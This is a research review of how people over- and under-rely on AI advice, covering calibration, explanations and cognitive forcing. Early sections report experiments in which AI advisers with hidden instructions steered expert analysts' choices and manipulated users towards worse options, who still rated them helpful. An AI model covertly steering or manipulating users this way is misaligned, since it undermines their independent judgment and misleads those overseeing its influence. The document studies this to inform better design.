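Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, who use data to estimate a programme's effects, to evaluate an advisory service for farms in a fictional cooperative and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or discontinue it. Farms had chosen whether to join, so those that joined might already have differed from the rest, and analysts had to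 correct for that. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the trial, reports that participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.8.

The task contained four analytical decisions and a final recommendation, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the list:

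| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time (difference-in-differences) |
| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight them | By production | Each farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

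A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without distorting the data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Participants didn't know about the coin flip or the instructions, and none of them guessed.

On the four analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An agent's support for an option made analysts 72 percentage points more likely to choose it. When the agent disagreed with a side an analyst had already taken, the analyst switched 60% of the time, 53 points more often than when the agent agreed.

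The direct effect on the final recommendation was far weaker. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to make a recommendation when the agent supported it, which means they followed the agent about 58% of the time, but this effect wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.069). Herdağdelen and colleagues also tested whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points and also wasn't significant (p = 0.110).

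An analyst could ignore the agent's opinion on whether to roll out the programme and still reach a conclusion that the agent's earlier advice had largely settled. The cooperative's board had set a threshold of around a 3% to 4% productivity gain, and the analytical choices could move the estimate above or below it. In an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

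Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. That low figure may partly reflect how people answer such questions, since someone asked why she compared changes over time will normally give a reason rather than name the colleague who suggested it. But a manager reading those explanations would learn almost nothing about how much the agent influenced the analysis.

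The agent also helped. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65. This comparison is weaker evidence because it was not randomised: all 50 analysts in the coin-flip trial had an agent. Even so, the size of the difference suggests that removing the agent would be a bad way to protect the analysts' independence.

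The trial has several limits. The researchers told the agent to take a side, used only one task with synthetic data, and tested participants who knew the statistical methods but were new to farming. Almost a third of the participants had two years of experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. KIberblick also reports that an agent without instructions to take a side wasn't neutral and picked the same five options in 91% of runs. So real agents have leanings too, though they may not argue for them as insistently.

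None of this counts as a bias under the usual definition of overreliance, because neither option was wrong. An analyst who sees little difference between two methods and picks the one she hears a good argument for has done nothing unreasonable. She also has some reason to treat the agent's preference as evidence, because an adviser who favours an option has usually compared it with the alternative.

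The coin flips show that the same analysts would mostly have found the opposite argument just as convincing. The agent rarely explained why a competent person might choose the other option, and on 39% of decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its view before the analyst had expressed one, so many analysts probably had no opinion to overturn. "Bias" seems too strong a word for each separate choice, and it fits better when an analyst believes she has weighed two options but has considered only one.

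The harm is easier to see across many analysts than in one. If 50 teams use the same model and it leans the same way each time, they will reach similar conclusions, and a reader may take their agreement for 50 independent confirmations. Reviewers looking for mistakes won't catch this, because none of the teams has made one.

An AI adviser with a hidden objective can exploit the same tendency. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The 233 participants rated options for everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to deal with criticism at work, before and after talking to an AI adviser. Each decision had one option designed to be best and three worse ones. Advisers secretly instructed to promote a worse option raised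 the odds that people preferred it roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 86.8% of the people who talked to one such adviser still called it helpful, as did 78.9% of those who talked to another that also used established influence tactics. People's satisfaction therefore gave little warning that they had ended up with worse choices.

### Why people reject good advice

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, although it led to far more wrong decisions in the 10 datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. People under-rely on AI partly because they give too little weight to advice in general. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about 30% of the way towards outside advice on average, when moving halfway would often have been better.

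Seeing a machine make mistakes can also lead people to reject its good recommendations. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, for example about how well MBA students would do. People who had seen the model's forecasts, including its errors, were less likely to bet on it than people who hadn't, even when they had also seen it beat the human. They seem to have been more forgiving of a human's errors than of the model's, perhaps because they expected the human to learn from them and the model to repeat them.

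That expectation is sometimes reasonable. If a refund system misreads one handwritten 7, it will probably misread others, and the clerk is right to distrust it on handwriting. Aversion becomes a mistake when she also stops using it for typed receipts, or goes back to a method whose errors are more frequent but harder to notice.

This looks like the opposite of the experiment by Jones and colleagues, where students kept following a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row. The difference may be that Dietvorst's participants had a clear alternative forecaster to bet on, while the students felt unsure of the answer and had a chatbot arguing with them. Perhaps people drop a machine after an error only if they have something else to rely on.

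False alarms are a common kind of visible error. The TRICORDER trial (2026) gave British general practices an AI stethoscope that listens for signs of heart disease. After a year, about 70% of the practices had stopped using it or rarely used it. Patients examined with it were more than twice as likely to be diagnosed with heart failure, although doctors may have picked patients they were already worried about. About two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. A screening tool can be worth using at that rate, because a follow-up blood test is cheap and missing a case of heart failure can do serious harm, but each false alarm adds work for a busy practice.

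A doctor may think well of a device and still not use it if it makes a short appointment longer, so low uptake doesn't prove distrust. The effort of using an AI pushes people towards under-reliance, just as the effort of checking it pushes them towards overreliance.

People sometimes get almost no benefit from good advice that is available to them. Sánchez reports a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 92%. The scores don't show whether the physicians saw the right diagnosis and rejected it, or asked questions that never brought it up. Only rejecting it would be under-reliance on advice they had received, and better training in how to use the model would help only if the problem was their questions.

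Even a label can change how people respond to advice. In an experiment in *PNAS Nexus* (2026), graders treated identical advice differently when they were told it came from an AI. A label can also make people rely more on an algorithm. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), ordinary people estimating a stranger's weight from a photograph relied more on advice they believed came from an algorithm (0.45) than on the same advice from other people (0.30). In another of the paper's experiments, national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice and made less accurate forecasts as a result.

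### What tips people one way or the other

Whether people commit to an answer before seeing the AI's seems to strongly affect how much they rely on it. In the datasets where under-reliance dominated, people answered first, which gave them a position to defend. In the Anthropic trial, the agent usually gave its answer first, and people followed it. Even analysts who had already taken a side gave it up 60% of the time when the agent disagreed. However, they were facing a fluent argument on a question with no right answer, while people in most of the older experiments saw only the AI's answer, with no argument for it.

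In the pathology experiment, experts who were more confident when they worked alone relied less on the AI, but experts who felt more confident while using it relied on it more. The second kind of confidence may partly come from the AI, because a matching recommendation feels like confirmation. A clerk who says she's sure of a decision may therefore have checked it, or may only have seen that the AI's recommendation matched her own view.

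Time pressure doesn't have a consistent effect on how much people rely on AI. It made the pathologists rely on the AI more. They didn't switch from right to wrong answers more often, but when they did switch, their estimates ended up further from the truth. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found more reliance under time pressure and others found less. One plausible reason is that advice saves time only if taking it is quicker than deciding alone. A hurried person can read a number next to an image in a second, but may skip a long explanation.

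Expertise offers some protection against wrong recommendations, but not reliably. Qadir and Mumtaz describe a paradox in which novices rely on AI too much and experts too little. Several results fit this pattern. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as inexperienced ones, and the more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But in the Anthropic trial, neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably reduced the agent's influence. And in an older study that The Transmitter describes, 50 professionals read mammograms with and without detection software, and the six most skilled were significantly worse at finding difficult cancers when they used it. Software can mark the easy cancers and miss the hard ones. If readers start to treat unmarked images as clear, the best readers lose the most accuracy,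 because they would have found more of the hard cancers on their own.

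## Showing users how sure an AI is and why

A clerk who can't check every claim needs some sign of which recommendations to doubt. The most direct sign is a confidence score, the AI's estimate of the chance that it is right. Confidence calibration is how closely these scores match how often the AI is right.

Suppose the refund AI gives each of its 1,000 recommendations one of three scores. Once an audit has established the correct decisions, the office can compare the scores with the results in a reliability table:

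| AI's confidence | Claims | AI right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 700 | 686 | 98% | 1 point |
| 95% | 200 | 184 | 92% | 3 points |
| 90% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 10 points |

The AI is overconfident in every row, and most of all on the claims where it is least sure. The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and gives more weight to rows with more claims:

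expected calibration error = sum over all rows of (share of claims in the row × gap between confidence and share right)

Here that is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.03 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.023, so the scores are off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Real scores can take any value, so researchers first sort them into bands, such as 80–90%. The measure doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence.

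It also misses failures on tasks that have no single right answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) gives the example of asking GPT-4o for a random number between 1 and 10. It may answer 7 more than 60% of the time, which is too often for a random choice, even though each 7 is a valid answer. According to the paper, the usual measures are especially inadequate for agents, which repeatedly have to decide whether to act, gather evidence, verify a result or ask for help.

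### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Like the clerk's trust, an AI's confidence can be right on average but have no resolution. If the refund AI were right on 95% of claims and reported 95% confidence on every one, its calibration error would be zero, but the clerk couldn't tell which claims to check.

She needs scores that are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The standard measure of this is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. The AI in the table has an AUC of about 0.75, and the one that always reports 95% has an AUC of 0.5.

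Suppose the clerk has time to check 100 claims. If she picks the ones the AI scored at 90% confidence, she will find 20 of the 50 errors. If she picks 100 at random, she can expect to find five. She would find the same 20 if the AI's three scores were 60%, 50% and 40%, even though the calibration error would be 0.39. The office could also use its own records to correct those scores, for example by relabelling every 40% as 80%. But relabelling can't help if the AI gives every claim the same score.

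Calibration matters when someone uses the confidence score itself to decide how much checking to do. If a check catches half of the AI's errors and each missed error costs $50, a check on a claim scored at 90% appears to be worth $2.50, or five minutes of the clerk's time. But the AI is right on only 80% of those claims, so a check is worth $5, or ten minutes. An office that sends claims to a person whenever confidence falls below a fixed level would also check too little if the scores were too high.

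### Where a language model's confidence comes from

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for each possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, researchers can read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. For short answers, they can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read off the probability of "true". Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) used these methods on older models in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. They measured how well the probabilities separated correct answers from incorrect ones using AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was about 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for GPT-4o mini on trivia.

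The true-or-false method can fail on other tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) tested it on questions about tables, and Gemini's AUC was 0.51, about the same as guessing. Token probabilities may also be unavailable to people who build on a model. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) reports that they were unavailable for Claude 3.7 Sonnet through Amazon's Bedrock service.

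Anyone can instead ask the model the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. In that paper's tests, this cost about four times as much as a single answer. It also can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. If the refund AI always reads a certain handwritten 7 as a 1, ten readings will all agree on the wrong digit.

The cheapest method is to ask the model for a number. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared this with agreement in three mid-sized open models that reason at length before they answer. Their average AUCs were:

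| Signal | Maths | Other sciences | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one answer | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Agreement among eight answers | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Both signals, two answers | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Both signals, eight answers | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between answers helped far more than collecting extra answers. Two answers with both signals beat eight answers with agreement alone. Results were still poor in some subjects, such as law, where a single stated confidence had an AUC of only 0.57 and eight answers with both signals raised it to 0.68.

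Commercial models don't necessarily do better. On maths problems in *When Words Fall Short* (2026), stated confidence had an AUC of 0.64 for GPT-5 mini, 0.58 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.69 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with calibration errors between 0.14 and 0.30. These models are small and cheap, and larger ones may do better. A method trained to estimate confidence reached an AUC of 0.88, with a calibration error of 0.04. On the table questions, most models' stated confidence averaged 95% to 99%, which leaves little room to separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini's averaged 89%, and its AUC of 0.81 made it the best of the five models at stating its confidence, although the true-or-false method didn't work on it at all.

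The best signal depends on the model and the task, so an office should test several on its own claims before relying on one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on very hard questions and found that none of the three signals was reliable enough to be the only basis for deciding when the model should decline to answer, though it used only 50 questions per test.

### What training does to confidence

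Before releasing a language model, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This post-training makes the model far more useful, but it often damages calibration. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) found that post-training raised the calibration error of Mistral-Nemo-12B on factual questions from 0.017 to 0.264. Before post-training, the models in that study were confident and wrong on at most 0.5% of 22,267 questions. Afterwards, they often put more than 95% probability on answers they had made up.

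Steyvers and colleagues suggest that one cause is people's preference for long, detailed explanations, which teaches a model trained on their preferences to produce convincing ones. They also suggest that once a model has written an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Consistent with this, *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

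Test scoring is another cause, because it rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected score only when the guess was more likely to be right than wrong.

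Further training can restore some of a model's lost calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) took a small model already trained with reinforcement learning and made its confidence well calibrated again by training it to imitate example answers. Training it on preferences between pairs of answers made it more accurate but worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), training aimed at stated confidence cut one measure of calibration error from 0.18 to 0.10 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.31 to 0.18 on unfamiliar ones. The error on unfamiliar questions is still large, and users most need a warning when they ask such questions.

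### What people make of confident and hesitant answers

Most users never see a probability, so they judge from the wording of the answer, which can be just as fluent when the model is guessing. Steyvers and colleagues showed people questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People's estimates had an AUC of about 0.59 to 0.60 for telling right answers from wrong ones, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own probabilities. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

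Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People's AUC, which measures how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations. It was not meaningfully different, at 0.57, when they saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure".

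Participants had seen answers worded with low, medium or high confidence at random. The researchers then simulated a model whose wording matched its internal confidence by keeping only the cases where the two happened to match. People's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers did not become more accurate, because they knew too little about the subjects to find better ones. When participants in the multiple-choice experiments changed the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. A warning that the model is unsure is much more useful to someone who can look up the answer or ask a colleague.

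Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task:

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm pretty certain it's" | 80% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |

Every percentage is a multiple of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so the differences between neighbouring phrases may be partly noise. But the range from 4% to 88% is too wide to be noise. A developer who tells a model to "sound a little less certain" could therefore change users' behaviour far more than intended.

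Whether an AI expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people answered medical questions with help from an AI search engine. When its answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less and answered more accurately. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites this experiment as evidence that people are sensitive to phrasing.

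Their own experiment found much smaller effects. They showed each of 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about gardening, physics or medicine. Some answers came with an indicator of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a sentence. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Once they learned whether the answer was right, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust. A single screenshot with nothing at stake may understate the effect of these indicators in daily use. The experiment also measured opinions rather than decisions.

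Their interviews with eight users suggest that the effect was weak partly because people don't agree on what "confidence" means. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. One believed that a very confident AI had already double-checked its answer, so a high score, even one of only 85%, would give her a reason to stop checking. A label such as "right on about 17 of 20 similar claims" would be harder to misread that way, provided that the office had measured the rate.

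In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI expressed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice, but by only 2 points when it expressed low confidence in right advice or high confidence in wrong advice.

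In the group with helpful labels, every high-confidence label was on a right answer and every low-confidence label was on a wrong one. The paper calls these labels "calibrated", but they were closer to a perfect ranking of right answers above wrong ones. No real model's confidence scores separate right from wrong answers that well, so 20 points is probably more than a real score could add. The two groups also used different puzzles in a fixed order, so some of the difference may come from the puzzles. The experiment does show that people follow the labels closely. They were more likely to accept wrong advice when the label showed high confidence, and much more likely to reject right advice when it showed low confidence. A poor confidence score can therefore increase both overreliance and under-reliance.

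### Telling users about a model's limits in advance

Developers can also warn users before they start. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) gave each of 418 people in Britain one of five introductions to an AI that looks for skin cancer. One introduction explained that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. Participants then rated 15 predictions, each with a cancer score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that had influenced the AI.

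People who learned about this weakness rated individual predictions differently from people who had seen no examples. Learning about it had no reliable effect on their general trust in the system once the researchers accounted for how much each person trusted AI to begin with. The set of 15 cases people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well their case-by-case trust matched the AI's performance, and the type of introduction explained only about 3% more.

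Participants' trust also didn't become better calibrated over the 15 cases, but they never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. The researchers measured only ratings, so it's unclear whether the warning would have stopped anyone from acting on a wrong prediction. Still, a general warning at the start seems weak, because it describes a kind of error without identifying which cases contain it.

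### When explanations help

When an AI recommends refusing a claim, the clerk handling it may want to know why, but an explanation may not help her spot a mistake. In 2021, Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong. An explanation can make an answer more persuasive without giving the user any way to test it.

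In 2023, Vasconcelos and colleagues proposed that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In their study, people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve alone and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to verify. A line drawn through a maze is easy to verify because anyone can see whether it crosses a wall.

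The same reasoning applies to refunds. A full five-minute check costs more than it saves on an average claim, but a quicker one can be worthwhile. Suppose the AI marks the claim as late and shows the part of the receipt with the date. Looking at it takes ten seconds and costs about 8 cents. If this catches half of the misread dates and each error costs $50, it is worth doing even if the AI misreads only one date in 300. A paragraph about the refund policy would take longer to read and wouldn't help the reviewer check the date.

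Language models are a harder test of this account because they can write detailed reasons for almost anything. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 patients from short descriptions and scans. Some worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

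| Form of advice | GPT-4 right | Gain over radiologists alone | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| List of five | 65% for its first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped the radiologists recognise the model's errors. The comparison with the list supports this, since those who saw the list usually followed its first choice even when it was wrong. But radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often whether they saw the reasoning or only the plain diagnosis, so that comparison doesn't support the conclusion.

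Some of the gain may come from better advice, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step. The effect remained after a statistical adjustment for accuracy, but the reasoning had no significant effect on the cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or wrong in every format. The figures for wrong advice are also uncertain, since GPT-4 was wrong on only four to seven of the 20 cases in each format. GPT-4 alone still did better than every group of radiologists.

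The study is consistent with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account but doesn't strongly support it, because nobody measured how much effort each format saved. It does show that length alone doesn't explain why people accept a wrong answer. The lists and the step-by-step explanations were both roughly 200 words long, but radiologists followed wrong diagnoses at least twice as often with the lists. The radiologists also rated the formats as similarly helpful, so satisfaction ratings would not have shown which one worked best.

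Explanations may also fail to describe how the AI reached its answer. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that many explanations come from a second, simpler model that only approximates the first. They argue that experts should focus on verifying an AI's output instead of explaining it afterwards. This seems right for someone deciding whether to accept a single answer. If the AI shows the clerk the date on a receipt, she can read it herself, and it doesn't matter whether that date led to the AI's recommendation. But an engineer trying to find out why the AI keeps misreading dates would need a faithful explanation.

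### Sources and highlights

A citation makes checking easier only if the user opens it and the source supports the claim. Warren and colleagues review evidence that people often ignore links, and that AI systems sometimes misrepresent their sources or invent them. In one study they cite, sources made people more confident in their answers. People who checked the sources got better at judging when they could rely on the AI, though they still accepted some wrong answers.

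A link can raise trust among people who never open it. One user whom Warren and colleagues interviewed said that a link made it seem as if the AI had actually done research. Others had followed links to websites that didn't exist. They wanted short excerpts from the source next to the claim it supported, so they wouldn't have to search a whole page. Earlier work cited in the paper found that people engaged more with evidence when it opened inside the answer than when they had to follow a link.

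Highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer also shows people where to look. *Enhancing Intuitive Decision-Making and Reliance Through Human–AI Collaboration* (2025), a review of 84 studies, concluded that simple visual highlights prevented overreliance better than complex or interactive displays. In another experiment that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers.

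### How a model should word its answers

Many chatbots carry a notice that AI can make mistakes. The notice is true, but it is the same on every answer, so it doesn't help users choose what to check. A refund AI that reports 95% confidence on every claim has the same flaw. A hedge at the start of an answer is better if the model uses it only when it is unsure, but the reader still has to work out which part is doubtful.

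Doubt is most useful when the AI attaches it to a particular claim and explains what depends on that claim. For a refund request made on 2 April under a 30-day rule, the AI could show the handwritten date beside this message: "The purchase date is either 1 March or 7 March. If it is 1 March, the claim is two days late." The clerk then knows what to check and why, and can settle the question in seconds. If she can't read the digit either, she knows what to ask the customer.

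Any doubt the system expresses has to come from a signal that tracks how likely it is to be wrong. For example, the system could read the date several times and flag it when the readings disagree, which is more informative than asking the model to sound humble. It should leave out doubts that couldn't change the decision, such as an illegible shop name on a claim that is valid anyway. Otherwise the clerk will spend time on harmless details, or start rejecting good recommendations because they come with so many warnings.

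An AI's wording can't warn users about an error when the model is sure it is right, and post-training seems to make such errors more common. The AI should therefore show its evidence even for confident claims, at least those that decide the outcome. For example, if it is certain that a receipt says 1 March, the clerk should still be able to see the date on the receipt beside that statement.

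## Making people form their own judgment first

An AI can show its evidence beside every recommendation, but this helps only if the clerk looks at it. Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept an AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt experts who might otherwise act on a first impression. Its four common forms target different causes of overreliance:

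| What the interface does | Cause it targets |
|---|---|
| Asks for the person's own answer before showing the AI's | Anchoring on the AI's answer |
| Delays the AI's answer, for example by 30 seconds | Accepting too quickly to have formed any view |
| Shows the AI's answer only on request | Passively taking whatever is on the screen |
| Asks for a reason before the person can accept | Accepting because it takes less effort than checking |

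Showing advice only on request may also reduce under-reliance, because people sometimes resist unrequested advice that contradicts their first idea. People can easily get around the request for a reason when the AI writes its own arguments. A clerk could paste in the AI's reason without opening the file, much as analysts in the Anthropic trial repeated the agent's arguments.

### Fewer wrong answers accepted, but no better overall

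*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested the first three forms on 199 online participants. People looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI picked the right ingredient to replace in 75% of cases. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation at once. Others had to give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button before they saw them.

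| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | AI shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance, but on the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly.

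Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because forcing also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that in those cases people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it. The AI was right on three-quarters of the questions, so this small loss cancelled most of the gain.

People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system less tended to do better on the questions it got wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a likely reason people disliked the forcing designs. An analysis of more than 100 studies found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. If an office chose its interface by asking clerks which one they liked, it could easily pick the one that lets the most errors through.

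Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing mostly helped people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. In that half of the sample, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. In the other half it fell from 50% to 37%, which wasn't statistically significant. This is weaker evidence of unequal benefit than it sounds, because both halves improved by a similar amount at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong (21 and 17 percentage points). The half with a high need for cognition also liked the forcing designs less than the simple ones.

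*Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) found a clearer benefit. Trainee teachers in China read 12 classroom scenarios and chose a teaching plan and a reason for it. They also saw AI recommendations, half of which were misleading. When the advice was misleading, teachers who answered before seeing it got 53.5% of answers right, compared with 37.3% for those who saw it first. When the advice was good, the figures were 65.2% and 66.2%, which isn't a significant difference.

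Taken at face value, those figures mean that answering first helps overall whenever the AI is wrong more than about 6% of the time. But the one-point loss when the advice is good is very uncertain. The data don't rule out a loss of about ten points, in which case answering first would help overall only if the AI were wrong more than 38% of the time. An experiment in which half the advice is bad therefore can't show whether making people answer first would help with an AI that is right 95% of the time.

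The evidence on cognitive forcing is mixed. Raees and Papangelis's review lists it among the methods with positive effects, but *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026), a review of the roles people give language models, notes that forcing has sometimes made automation bias worse.

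*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of asking people questions about an AI's plan for a writing task. The 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five tasks, three of which contained planted errors. Some first had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, and some did both. People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors and those who got the what-if questions missed the most, but neither group differed significantly from people who got no questions. In one of the paper's statistical models, the assumption questions were associated with less accurate feedback. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

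### Doctors working with a failing AI

In all these experiments, the AI's error rate stayed the same. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested whether doctors would notice an AI getting worse. The 48 participants, 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They learned beforehand that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests, but it was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

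Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard each sound. The other half listened, gave an answer and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could revise.

Across both groups, participants' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They beat the AI in the last three blocks, so they weren't simply copying it. But they did worse than the answer-first group did before seeing the AI's advice, and those unaided answers did not get significantly worse over time. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, rising to 37.5% when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

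Answering first didn't help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the answer-first group got 52% right and the AI-first group 65%. The answer-first group therefore ended up agreeing with a wrong recommendation on 48% of sounds, even after committing to their own answers.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the doctors doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. In the answer-first group, doctors' confidence in their first, unaided answers had dropped by the third block, although those answers were as accurate as before. Their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth block. The advertised 96% may have led doctors to blame themselves when they and the AI disagreed.

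For any single sound, that would be reasonable. Suppose a doctor is right on 75% of sounds alone and believes that the AI is right on 96%. If their errors are independent, the AI has an 89% chance of being right whenever they disagree:

(0.25 × 0.96) ÷ (0.25 × 0.96 + 0.75 × 0.04) = 0.89

Frequent disagreement is the warning sign. With those accuracies, the doctor should expect to disagree with the AI on about three sounds in ten, but if the AI is always wrong, they will disagree on seven or eight. Keeping count would give the doctor good reason to suspect the AI, but they could keep deferring to it if they judged each case separately.

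This account is plausible but untested, and the experiment has several weaknesses. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as an extra sign of malfunction. Nobody can tell how much of the result came from this mismatch. The blocks always came in the same order, and a real system would rarely fall to 0% so quickly. Almost half the participants had no professional experience.

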